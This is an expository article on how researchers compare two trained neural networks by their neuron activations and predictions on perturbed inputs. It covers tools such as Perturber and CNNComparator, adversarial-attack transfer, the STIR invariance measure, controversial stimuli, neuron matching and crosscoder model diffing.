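# Comparing two trained networks through their neuron activations and predictions on the same perturbed inputs

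## What is compared when two networks see the same changed input

Researchers can find out how two trained neural networks differ by giving both the same input, perturbing it, and recording how each network's neuron activations and output respond. A perturbation is a controlled change to the input, such as blurring or rotating an image. Most work on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but researchers who study language models now ask similar questions.

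*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a web tool in which a user manipulates a three-dimensional scene while two networks classify the rendered picture. In one example, the first network was a standard model, trained in the ordinary way on ordinary photographs, and the second was adversarially trained. An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a network err, and adversarial training includes attacked images so that the network learns to resist them. When the user removed the texture from a dog, leaving a smooth, dog-shaped surface, the standard model's top class was "piggy bank" and the adversarially trained model's was "Siberian Husky", a breed of dog. Two neurons in the standard model that ordinarily respond to dogs also became less active.

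Both networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a series of layers, each applying small filters at every position of the previous layer's output. A neuron is one unit of a layer, which in a CNN means one channel, the output of one filter over the whole image. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input. A channel has a value at every image position, so its activations form a grid. An activation map displays this grid as a picture; Perturber colours high values red and negative values blue. For example, two neurons in a middle layer of the standard model respond to oriented patterns, and their maps change strongly when the user rotates a textured race car. A paired activation view shows the map of a neuron in one network beside the map of its counterpart in the other. It assumes a neuron correspondence, meaning that the two neurons do the same job.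 Sietzen and colleagues tried to secure this correspondence by starting the second network's training from the first one's weights.

Often the observer wants one number per neuron instead of a whole map. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) takes the maximum over the grid. The mean is an obvious alternative, but it can give a different result. If a perturbation changes a map's four values from 10, 6, 0 and 0 to 10, 0, 0 and 0, the maximum stays at 10 while the mean drops from 4 to 2.5.

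A classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who built *VAC-CNN* to compare many networks at once, call the full list of probabilities for an image its confidence vector. With a thousand classes, the full list is too long to read easily, so tools show the top-k predictions, which are the k classes with the highest scores, in order. Perturber shows the top five, as logits or as probabilities. The arithmetic is the same for a language model, where the candidates are tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

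Two networks can behave differently because of their architecture (the arrangement of their layers and connections), training data, seed or training recipe. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The recipe is everything else about training, including the objective, any data augmentation, the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training. The two networks in the dog example share an architecture, Inception-V1, and a dataset, ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 90 of them dog breeds. Their recipes differ in more than one way, since the adversarially trained model was trained on attacked images and for about 50,000 more steps.

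### The four cells

In the basic design, networks A and B each receive the original input x and the perturbed input x′, which gives four cells. The cells here contain illustrative activations for one neuron in A and its counterpart in B.

| | Original input x | Perturbed input x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | A(x) = 10 | A(x′) = 7 |
| Network B | B(x) = 4 | B(x′) = 2 |

People easily confuse three questions about the table: whether the networks differ on the original input, whether each network's response changes when the input is perturbed, and whether the two responses change by different amounts. The left column shows that the networks differ on the original input, with responses of 10 and 4. Each row shows that the network's response changes. A network's response change is the difference between its response to the original input and its response to the perturbed input. Answering the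 third question therefore means comparing A(x) − A(x′) with B(x) − B(x′), which requires all four cells.

None of these answers follows from the others. If B's neuron had gone from 4 to 1, the networks would have had different activations on the original input, but those activations would still have changed by the same amount, 3. The same is true of predictions. If the standard model had already ranked "piggy bank" first for the dog before its texture was removed, removing the texture would not have caused the mistake.

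Published comparisons often fill only part of the table. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) uses a single row. In its illustrative case, one network receives a photograph of a cat and a copy with one pixel altered, and classifies the copy as a dog. Its activations on the copy still look quite unlike those that most pictures of dogs produce. This case does not show whether another network would have behaved the same way. Li and colleagues, in one of their case studies, report the right-hand column, where a standard network classified 31.79% of images correctly under attack and an adversarially trained one 69.49%. Calculating how far each network's accuracy fell, rather than the gap of almost 38 points between them under attack, also requires their accuracies without the attack, which adversarial training can change too.

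### Absolute and relative response change

In the table, neuron A's activation fell by 3 and neuron B's by 2, so A changed more in absolute terms. B changed more in relative terms, because it lost 50% of its starting value while A lost 30%. The claim "A responded more strongly" is therefore true only of the absolute change, and is incomplete without that qualification.

The absolute change can mislead when the networks come from separate training runs. Many networks use an activation function that leaves positive values as they are and sets negative ones to zero. In such a network, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2.5 and divide its outgoing weights by 2.5 without changing any prediction. After this rescaling, B's neuron has an activation of 10 on the original input and 5 on the changed one. Its absolute change is now 5, larger than A's 3, but its relative change is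 still 50%. This is probably less of a problem when one network started from the other's weights, as in Perturber, but further training may still shift a neuron's scale.

Relative change has its own trouble, which is with small numbers. A neuron that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 has risen by 200%, and one that starts from zero has no relative change at all, because the denominator vanishes. Zeng, Haleem and colleagues (2017), in *CNNComparator*, met this problem when they compared network weights, most of which lie close to zero. Their remedy was to divide the difference between two values by the average of their sizes:

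d(x, y) = 2|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

In this formula, x and y are the two values, and the result always lies between 0 and 2. For the activations in the table, it gives 0.35 for A and 0.67 for B, so B still has the higher score. Even a very small change can get the maximum score of 2, as when a neuron goes from 0 to 0.001. The measure also drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether a value rose or fell.

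One can also divide the change in a neuron's activation by the standard deviation of that activation over many images. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for A's neuron and 2 for B's, A moved by two standard deviations and B by one, so A again shows the larger change. For predictions, Sietzen and colleagues similarly divide the movement of a network's top logits by the standard deviation of all its logits. No single denominator is right for every purpose, so it is sensible to report the four raw values with the measure to let readers see whether the ranking depends on the choice of denominator.

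### What accuracy scores leave out

The usual way to compare classifiers is by accuracy, the share of test images for which the top class matches the label. Accuracy is easy to compute and covers many images. But Li and colleagues point out that many current models differ only marginally on such summary scores, and networks with equal scores can behave quite differently. Two networks that each classify 80 of the same 100 images correctly may both be right on as few as 60 of them.

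Accuracy also requires a correct label, which a perturbed image may not have. For example, Perturber can gradually morph a dog into a cat, and at some point human observers no longer agree on what the picture shows. Accuracy is then undefined, but the four cells are still usable because they record what each network did before and after the change, regardless of which was right.

A perturbation may halve the lead of "Siberian Husky" over the next most likely class without changing the top class, and therefore without changing the accuracy. *Diff Mining* (2026) bases a method for language models on this observation. It compares a model's logits on the same text before and after fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose). Subtle shifts in the logits can reveal what the fine-tuning was for, even when the text is unrelated to it and the model's written answers look unchanged.

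The prediction "piggy bank" shows that the standard model was wrong, and the drop in its dog neurons' activations suggests where to look for the reason. Xuan and colleagues criticize purely quantitative comparisons for not revealing what causes a difference in performance. But one dog in one rendered scene is a very small sample, so a striking pair of activation maps cannot support a general statement about a network the way accuracy over 50,000 images can.

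### Describing, predicting and explaining a difference

A filled table at least describes how the two networks responded to the inputs tested. For example, it can show that they chose different classes for a particular dog, seen from a particular angle and without texture. Recording the values correctly is enough to establish such a statement.

A prediction goes beyond the inputs already tried. For example, a user might predict that the adversarially trained model will also correctly classify other objects without texture, such as a fire engine. The user can test this on new objects without knowing why it would be true. Plausible predictions do sometimes fail; a participant in the Perturber study expected a network trained on images in painted styles to be noticeably more vulnerable to blur than the standard model, but in the scene he chose it was not.

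People most often claim too much when they name the cause of a difference between two networks. Sietzen and colleagues' network trained on painted styles, which was meant to rely less on texture, also kept predicting a breed of dog when the texture was gone. Two quite different training methods led to the same visible result, so an observer who saw only the display and did not know how the second network was trained could not have told which method was responsible. Attributing a difference to architecture or to training data requires networks that differ in that respect and in as little else as possible.

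A second causal claim is that, within one network, the drop in the dog neurons' activations changed the top class. Observing both changes does not establish this, because the missing texture may have caused both. Settling the question would require an intervention, such as holding the neurons at their original values and checking whether the network predicts "dog" again.

### From CNNComparator to language models

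Over about a decade, the method has spread to pairs of networks that have less and less in common. CNNComparator, the 2017 system by Zeng and colleagues, compared a network with its own earlier state. Their example was a classifier of 17 kinds of flower after 10 and after 100 passes through its training data. They did not compare separate training runs, because different random initial weights make the results hard to interpret. Perturber (2021) compared two differently trained networks while the user changed the input live, but the second network still had to be derived from the first. CAN (2024) removed that requirement by matching neurons to concepts that people can name, so networks with different architectures and numbers of neurons can share one display. By then researchers were already comparing language models by learned features, which are patterns spread over many neurons. *Sparse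 Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an algorithm that learns one common dictionary of features from the activations of both models. Their crosscoder had a million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied the technique to models with different architectures, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

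These feature comparisons start from ordinary text given to both models (the left column of the table) and need no perturbed copy of it. Their advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they artificially strengthened these features, the models' answers shifted accordingly. A paired activation view lacks this kind of intervention.

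The label "belongs to one model only" may be unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces part of the problem to the crosscoder's training, which can make a feature appear exclusive to the fine-tuned model even though the base model's activations contain it too.

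## When two networks have been given the same perturbation

The four-cell design assumes that networks A and B receive the same perturbed input x′. "Same" can mean that the two networks get identical pixels, that the changes are equally strong by some measure, or that a human would describe both pictures in the same way. Often all three are true. If a researcher rotates a photograph of a dog by ten degrees and gives the file to both networks, the pixels and the angle match and the picture still shows a dog. In other cases, the researcher has to choose which of the three to preserve.

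### Identical pixels, equal strength and equal meaning

Two networks can start from the same file and still receive different numbers at their first layers, because each has its own preprocessing. This usually resizes the picture, crops it and normalizes it (subtracts a fixed mean from every pixel value and divides by a fixed standard deviation). Noise that raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, all across the picture, can cancel out before it reaches a network whose preprocessing halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels. Cropping can also remove a perturbation completely. A common procedure resizes the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which discards 23% of the area, so a change near the edge may reach only a network whose preprocessing doesn't crop.

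Normalization is less harmful, but it can make the same perturbation appear stronger for one network than for the other. On pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 becomes 0.08 after division by 0.25 and 0.04 after division by 0.5. The pictures are identical and each network learned with its own scale, so the factor of two does not mean that one network received a stronger perturbation. It is better to measure strength on the pixels, before normalization.

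Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. They left out networks with unusually small or large inputs, and when the two networks in a pair still differed in input size, they resized the perturbed image from one to fit the other. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which may destroy part of a finely tuned perturbation, so a weak response in the second network may be due to the resizing. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this by choosing four networks that all take 224 × 224 inputs with the same normalization. When such a choice is impossible, one can run the original and perturbed images through each network's preprocessing and check how much of the difference between them remains.

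Whether two perturbations are equally strong depends on how strength is measured. For changes to pixels, researchers mostly use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm grows with the number of values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values and one of 224 × 224 has 150,528. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.018 in the small image and 0.0026 in the large one, so perturbations with equal L2 norms are not equally strong at different resolutions. Different kinds of perturbation also have no fixed conversion between them, such as between ten degrees of rotation and an L∞ change of 4/255. A researcher could define strength by its effect, for example by blurring until each network loses ten points of accuracy, but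 the two networks' accuracy losses would then be equal by design, and the comparison would have to be about the amount of blur.

If two perturbations count as the same when they have equal meaning, a person has to judge whether they do. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues observe in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) that most robustness research already relies on human judgment implicitly, since it tests networks on changes that people consider irrelevant. Researchers can safely assume that people will consider a change irrelevant only when it is tiny. With a larger change, people may agree with the network's new answer, as Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte point out in *Controversial stimuli* (2019). For example, if someone alters a handwritten 3 until it looks like a 7, a network that then outputs "7" is correct.

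Some perturbations leave no clear right answer. When Sietzen and colleagues cut the picture of their dog into a grid and shuffled the pieces, the standard model kept predicting a dog breed up to a 7 × 7 grid, and it is hard to say whether that is a success. Calling one network better than another on such pictures requires asking people what they see and letting them express doubt. Golan and colleagues had observers rate the probability of each digit separately, without requiring the ratings to add up to 100%, so an observer could report two digits in one image or none.

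### Perturber's families of perturbation

Sietzen and colleagues sort Perturber's more than 20 controls into seven families. Some alter the three-dimensional scene before the program renders it, and others alter the rendered image.

| Family | What the user changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Camera angle, distance and position | Scene |
| Scene | Background, lighting, texture of the object | Scene |
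| Shape | Gradual morph from dog to cat, or from fire truck to race car | Scene |
| Color | Hue, saturation, contrast, fading to black | Picture |
| Frequency | Strength of fine detail or of broad light and dark areas | Picture |
| Patch shuffling | Order of the cells in a k × k grid | Picture |
| Adversarial | Pixel changes computed from a network | Picture |

For every family of perturbations except the adversarial one, the user sets a slider independently of either network. Both networks then receive the same pixels, but the test can still favor one of them. Earlier research that Sietzen and colleagues cite found that adversarially trained networks were robust to high-frequency changes (fine detail) but very sensitive to low-frequency ones. Such a network could look better or worse than a standard one depending on which frequency slider the user moves, so one family of perturbations is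 not enough to rank two networks in general.

In photographs, factors tend to occur together. For example, a picture of a sled dog usually also contains snow, a harness and bright light. In the rendered scene, each factor is a separate parameter, so a user can change one and hold the rest fixed. Sietzen and colleagues used this to morph the dog into a cat, varying shape and texture independently. The standard model predicted a cat breed when they changed only the texture, but not when they changed only the shape.

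The rendered scene is less realistic than a photograph. Sietzen and colleagues defend it with two older studies, which found a fairly small gap between synthetic and real images for high-level vision tasks and consistent CNN responses to both. Those findings are reasonable support for using a textured dog on a plausible background, but weaker support for using a dog with a cat's fur or no texture, since the training photographs probably contained nothing like it. A difference between two networks on such a picture may reflect how each handles unfamiliar images in general. Perturber also comes with only four objects, though users can upload more. A finding from the scene is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on photographs, as Sietzen and colleagues did with one about backgrounds.

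### Adversarial attacks and the network they come from

Adversarial attacks are the hard case because the perturbation itself depends on a network. Perturber uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds an attack in small steps. For an L∞ attack meant to suppress the correct class, the usual update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct class, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL contains the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε, the maximum strength of the attack, from the original and keeps all values within the valid range. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255,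 a pixel that starts at 100 ends between 92 and 108. To push the image towards a chosen target class, the attack replaces y with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. An L2 attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Π shrinks the total change if its L2 norm exceeds ε.

In Perturber, each button press performs one attack step of size ε/8. The user chooses ε, the norm, the target class and the network that supplies the gradient. The choice of network matters because an attack from network A exploits A's particular weaknesses. It often works on network B too, which researchers call transfer, but usually less well. Two networks allow four tests, because an attack from either one can be tried on both.

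| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack computed on A | A's own weakness | B's susceptibility to transfer from A |
| Attack computed on B | A's susceptibility to transfer from B | B's own weakness |

In each row, both networks receive identical images, but the attack was designed for only one of them. The diagonal from top left to bottom right uses the same procedure and the same ε for both networks, but gives them different images. No choice of cells gives the networks identical images and also an attack tailored to each network alone. One could compute a single attack on the sum of both losses, but it might mainly increase the loss of whichever network is easier to mislead.

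Hwang and colleagues use the off-diagonal cells to measure similarity. They take the images that both networks classify correctly, attack each one using A, test the result on B, and then do the reverse. Their score is the logarithm of the average percentage of errors, with a small floor to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If A's attacks cause errors in B on 30% of the images and B's attacks cause errors in A on 50%, the score is log 40, or about 3.7, against a maximum of log 100, about 4.6. Swapping the two percentages would give the same score, so it doesn't show which network's attacks transfer better. The measure also assumes that the attacks succeed on the network they came from. Hwang and colleagues note that this can fail with adversarially trained networks, and low transfer from such a network may just mean that the attack was weak.

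One of Perturber's own examples is hard to interpret because Sietzen and colleagues do not say which network was used to compute the attack. A study participant attacked a picture of a fire truck with the target class "badger". Afterwards the probability of "fire engine" was 0.1% in the standard model and 6% in the adversarially trained one. Some cat-related neurons in the standard model became more active, while their counterparts in the other model hardly changed. Both networks received the same pixels, since Perturber applies the perturbation to a single shared picture. If the attack was computed from the standard model, the adversarially trained model faced only a transferred attack, which is an easier test than the standard model faced. If it was computed from the adversarially trained model, that model did better even on an attack designed for it, which would be a much stronger result.

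The participant thought the example confirmed that attacks affect only the standard model, but Sietzen and colleagues report that the probability fell in both models. If the probability in the adversarially trained model had started near 90%, its fall to 6% would be a successful attack by most standards, even if "badger" never became the top prediction.

A similar doubt applies to Li and colleagues' results. *CAN* reports accuracies under attack of 31.79% for a standard ResNet-50 and 69.49% for an adversarially trained one. The attack used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε, and aimed each image at an unrelated class 500 places further along ImageNet's list. The paper does not state which network supplied the gradients or how large ε was. It refers to one "set" of adversarial examples, which suggests that both networks received the same images, perhaps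 computed on the standard one. If so, the adversarially trained network was never attacked directly. For comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues' study classified 71.0% of unperturbed images correctly and 46.5% under a direct PGD attack of 100 steps. An accuracy of almost 70% would fit an attack transferred from the standard network, but it would also fit a weak direct attack. The gap between the two ResNet-50s is real, but it cannot be called a difference in resistance to direct attack until the source of the gradients is known.

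A fair report would therefore give all four accuracies in the table, the accuracies without an attack, and ε.

### Perturbations defined by a network

An attack looks for a small change in the pixels that makes a large difference to a network. Nanda and colleagues turn this around and look for changes, however large, that make no difference to one network, and then ask whether they make a difference to the other. A network is invariant to a change if its representation, meaning the activations of a whole layer, stays the same. Two inputs x and x′ are identically represented by network A if A(x′) = A(x), where A(x) now stands for the representation of x. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so in practice they require only

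‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the bars denote the length of a vector and δ is a small tolerance. In terms of the four cells, the response change of A is almost zero by construction, and B's row holds the result.

To find such an input, Nanda and colleagues start from an image of random pixels and use gradient descent to reduce the distance between its representation and that of x. This is called representation inversion, and the result is an inverted image. They repeat it for a batch of images X to get a batch X′, and then compare B's representations of the two batches. For the comparison they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for sets of representations that reaches 1 when they match up to rotation and overall scale. Averaging over k batches of inverted images gives their measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations:

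STIR(B | A) = (1/k) Σ CKA( B(X), B(X′) )

The network after the bar, here A, is the reference, on which Nanda and colleagues inverted the images. Researchers more often use CKA to compare A(X) with B(X), the activations of two networks on the same original images. Nanda and colleagues argue that this comparison cannot reveal shared invariance, because invariance concerns what happens when the input changes, and this comparison leaves the input unchanged.

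The measure was tested on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The networks in the first two rows below differ only in their random seed.

| Networks A and B | CKA on original images | STIR(A \| B) | STIR(B \| A) | Worst-case STIR(A \| B) | Worst-case STIR(B \| A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 | 0.562 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.096 | 0.078 |
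| A adversarially trained, B standard | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.509 | 0.054 | 0.070 |

CKA on the original images rates the two standard networks as slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones, while STIR rates the adversarially trained pair as much more alike. Two standard networks with the same architecture, data and recipe represent ordinary images in almost the same way, yet many changes that leave one unaffected alter the other. Changing only the seed produces a STIR as low as 0.6, so finding that score between two different architectures does not by itself show that the architectures are responsible.

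The measure has a direction because one network can ignore every change that the other ignores, plus some that it doesn't. Suppose A ignores color and is otherwise identical to B. Any change that leaves B's representation alone also leaves A's alone, so STIR(A | B) is high. But A's inverted images may have arbitrary colors, to which B responds, so STIR(B | A) is lower. Nanda and colleagues compared three networks that classified 51.5%, 34.6% and 0% of images correctly under attack. In each pair, the score was higher when the more robust network was the reference. For the two less robust networks, the scores were 0.52 and 0.34. They suggest that adversarial training removes "bad" invariances, where a standard network ignores changes it should respond to.

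The worst-case columns use a different search, which looks for the input that moves the other network's representation furthest among all those that the reference network represents like x. The scores fall below 0.1 even for the two adversarially trained networks, probably because the search has so much freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 has only 512 neurons, so holding one network's representation fixed leaves a huge number of possible images, and the search can move any distance from x. Two networks would need almost exactly the same invariances to score high. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks, and use ordinary inverted images for the rest of their experiments.

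To check STIR, they measured how much they had to change the pixels to move one network's representation while keeping the other's fixed. The average L2 change was about 8.6 for the two standard networks and about 17 for the two adversarially trained ones. They take this as confirmation that the adversarially trained networks share more invariances. The results for the mixed pair, with one network of each kind, fit less well, because the direction with the lower STIR (0.405) needed a change of 19.3, while the direction with the higher STIR (0.509) needed only 7.4. This is probably because small changes have little effect on an adversarially trained network's representation, whatever the other network does, which may also account for part of the 17.

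STIR also shows that two networks can be similarly robust without having the same invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with three adversarial training methods. The methods led to similar accuracy, both with and without attacks, but most pairs of networks had STIR scores of only around 0.5. Scores were much higher for VGG16, another architecture, so the result may not be general.

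### Inputs chosen to make networks disagree

Ordinary test images are a poor place to look for differences between accurate networks. If two networks each classify 99% of images correctly, they can disagree on at most 2%. Golan and colleagues therefore generate controversial stimuli, which are inputs that lead two networks to clearly different answers. For networks A and B and two classes, say 7 and 3, the simplest form of their score for an image x is

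c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that A gives to class 7. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and B gives 0.8 to "3", the score is 0.8. If B gives only 0.1 to "3", the score drops to 0.1, however confident A is. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the image to raise the score and accepted results of at least 0.75. Such an image does not always exist, since two networks might assign the same images to both classes.

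An ordinary adversarial example is a special case in which the disagreement is between one network and whoever decides the correct label. With two networks, no label is needed, because if they give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong. The source problem is also milder because the search uses both networks and both receive the same pixels. Golan and colleagues applied the method to nine classifiers of handwritten digits and showed 30 people 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary ones. When both networks in a pair had been trained only to map images to labels, the images mostly looked like nothing to a human, which counted against both networks. When one of the pair had L2 adversarial training, the images contained traces of recognizable digits, and people tended to agree with that network.

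Images of this kind cannot show how often two networks disagree in normal use, because the search keeps only images on which they disagree. The results also depend on which images the search can consider. *Controversial stimuli* allowed any arrangement of pixels, and later researchers have tried to keep the images natural. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits on which two networks disagree in order to study how people differ from one another. It needed extra guidance because images on which networks disagree are often noisy. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) extended the idea from classes to representations by selecting sets of face pairs for which six models predicted different degrees of similarity. On these sets, every layer of each model was clearly distinct from all the layers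 of the other models, but the experimenters produced this separation by choosing the faces.

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, with four adversarially trained networks. They searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, so that each image would contain some object-like form. Their evolutionary search tried 22 candidates per round and moved towards the better ones, using only the networks' output probabilities and not their gradients. This produced 1,008 images on which a pair of networks chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten judgments per image.

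Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network, while the other participants' majority choice matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches the person's choice on every image, so the informative result is that no network stood out. In a simulation where one network's predictions did match human judgment, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement.

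On images designed for other pairs, the same four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. As with attacks, a network does worse on inputs computed against it, so comparing a network that took part in the search with one that did not would be unfair. Seventeen other networks that took no part in the search agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the images. Reznik and colleagues do not attribute the differences between networks to architecture, because the training recipes also differed and they had only one trained copy of each network, so the effect of the seed is unknown.

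## Which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other

A paired activation view shows two neurons side by side on the assumption that they do the same job. Pairing neurons by position, such as neuron 222 of a layer in network A with neuron 222 of that layer in network B, is usually a mistake if the networks were trained from different seeds, even when they have the same architecture.

### Why a neuron's number carries no meaning

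Suppose you swap two neurons in a layer, moving each one's incoming weights and bias along with it, and then swap the matching weights in the next layer. Every neuron in the next layer now adds up the same terms in a different order and gets the same sum, so the network's output stays the same for every input. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into activations h = φ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b the biases, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. The next layer multiplies h by its own weights V. If the matrix P reorders the neurons, then

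VPᵀ φ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀP φ(Wx + b) = Vh

because PᵀP leaves everything in place. A layer of 96 neurons has 96!, or about 10¹⁵⁰, orderings that all compute the same function. The random initial weights largely decide which one a training run ends up with. The same holds for the hidden neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers.

In a small example of the problem, neurons 1 and 2 of network A have activations (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) on three inputs. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The table gives the correlation of each neuron in A with each neuron in B.

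| | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, neuron 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, neuron 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Pairing neurons by number gives a correlation of 0.5 for both pairs, while pairing each neuron with its best match gives 1. If a perturbation turns the first input into the second, neuron 1 of A falls from 1 to 0 while neuron 1 of B rises from 0 to 1. A view that pairs neurons by number would therefore show the networks reacting in opposite ways, although they compute the same thing.

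### How a paired activation view works

In Perturber, the user selects two networks, a layer and a group of neurons, and the tool shows two kinds of picture for each of these neurons in both networks. The activation map shows where in the current scene the neuron responds. The feature visualization is meant to show what kind of pattern it responds to. To make one, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the picture activates it strongly. The picture may contain edges at one angle for a neuron in an early layer, or a dog's head for a neuron in a later layer.

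Feature visualizations do not depend on the scene, so Sietzen and colleagues computed them all in advance. They covered 5,808 neurons at many stages of fine-tuning, which took a month of computing and produced about 300,000 images. The activation maps, however, must update live as the user makes changes. The team tried Grad-CAM for these, a method that uses gradients to highlight the image regions relevant to a chosen class, but rejected it as too slow. An activation map needs only an ordinary run of the network, but it shows a neuron's activity whether or not that activity matters to the prediction.

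Inception-V1 has thousands of neurons, far too many for one screen, so users choose from ready-made groups of between one and about 70 neurons. Some groups come from the Circuits project, whose researchers sorted this architecture's neurons into families by what they seem to detect. Sietzen and colleagues added groups related to dogs, cats, race cars and fire trucks. The groups probably describe the standard model. If so, the view can show that a known dog neuron weakened after fine-tuning, but it will easily miss a neuron that became a dog neuron only during fine-tuning. Sietzen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the neurons most affected by a perturbation can take a long time, and they planned to look for better ways to select them.

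None of this establishes that the two neurons in a pair correspond to each other. There are three possible reasons to think they do: the networks started from the same weights, the neurons have similar activations, or both neurons respond to the same nameable concept.

### Pairing by shared starting weights

Sietzen and colleagues pair neurons by number because both of their variants started from the standard model's weights, although fine-tuning then adjusted every layer. They consider this shared start necessary for assuming that neurons with the same number respond similarly in both networks. Zeng and colleagues rely on an even closer relationship in *CNNComparator*, where both networks are snapshots of a single training run.

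The argument holds for a neuron's position. Training moves the weights in small steps, and the order of neurons doesn't affect the loss, so nothing pushes two neurons to swap places. But a neuron can still come to respond to different features. In Zeng and colleagues' flower classifier, the image patches that most activated a channel differed between the two snapshots. They describe the patches as more abstract after 10 passes through the data and more detailed after 100. The later snapshot also mistook a daffodil for a buttercup, which they attribute to its features becoming focused on yellow.

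The same doubt applies to neuron 222 of layer mixed4a, a middle layer of Inception-V1, in Perturber. Sietzen and colleagues show its feature visualizations in the standard model, the adversarially trained model and the model trained on painted styles, and they note clear differences. The differences are more distinct when the program creates the visualizations by adjusting pixels directly than when it adjusts the image's frequency components, although the frequency method gives more natural-looking results.

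A change in what a neuron detects would affect the conclusions drawn from the view. When Sietzen and colleagues reduced the dog to a silhouette facing the camera, dog neurons in the model trained on painted styles still responded. They infer that this model has a more stable representation of a frontal dog head. That is plausible, but the same maps would appear if, instead of detecting its original feature more reliably, a neuron had switched from detecting fur to detecting outlines.

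One can test the assumption that neurons with the same number correspond by running both networks on a large set of ordinary photographs and correlating the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. If the assumption holds, most neurons should correlate most strongly with the neuron of the same number, and that correlation should be high. Testing intermediate stages also helps, because a neuron might stop responding early in fine-tuning and recover later, which a comparison of the first and last networks would miss. Perturber includes 17 saved stages of the adversarial fine-tuning and seven of the other fine-tuning, so a user can at least follow a neuron from one stage to the next.

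### Matching neurons by their activations

Neurons in separately trained networks have no shared numbering, so researchers have to find which ones correspond. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture from different random initial weights. The architecture was a slightly modified version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

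The researchers recorded each neuron's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set, at every image position. They then calculated the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of another:

c(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the two neurons' activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over images and positions. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can match equivalent neurons even when their activations are very different. In the second layer, for example, a neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27. In a paired view with one color scale, such neurons would look quite different even if they had the same function.

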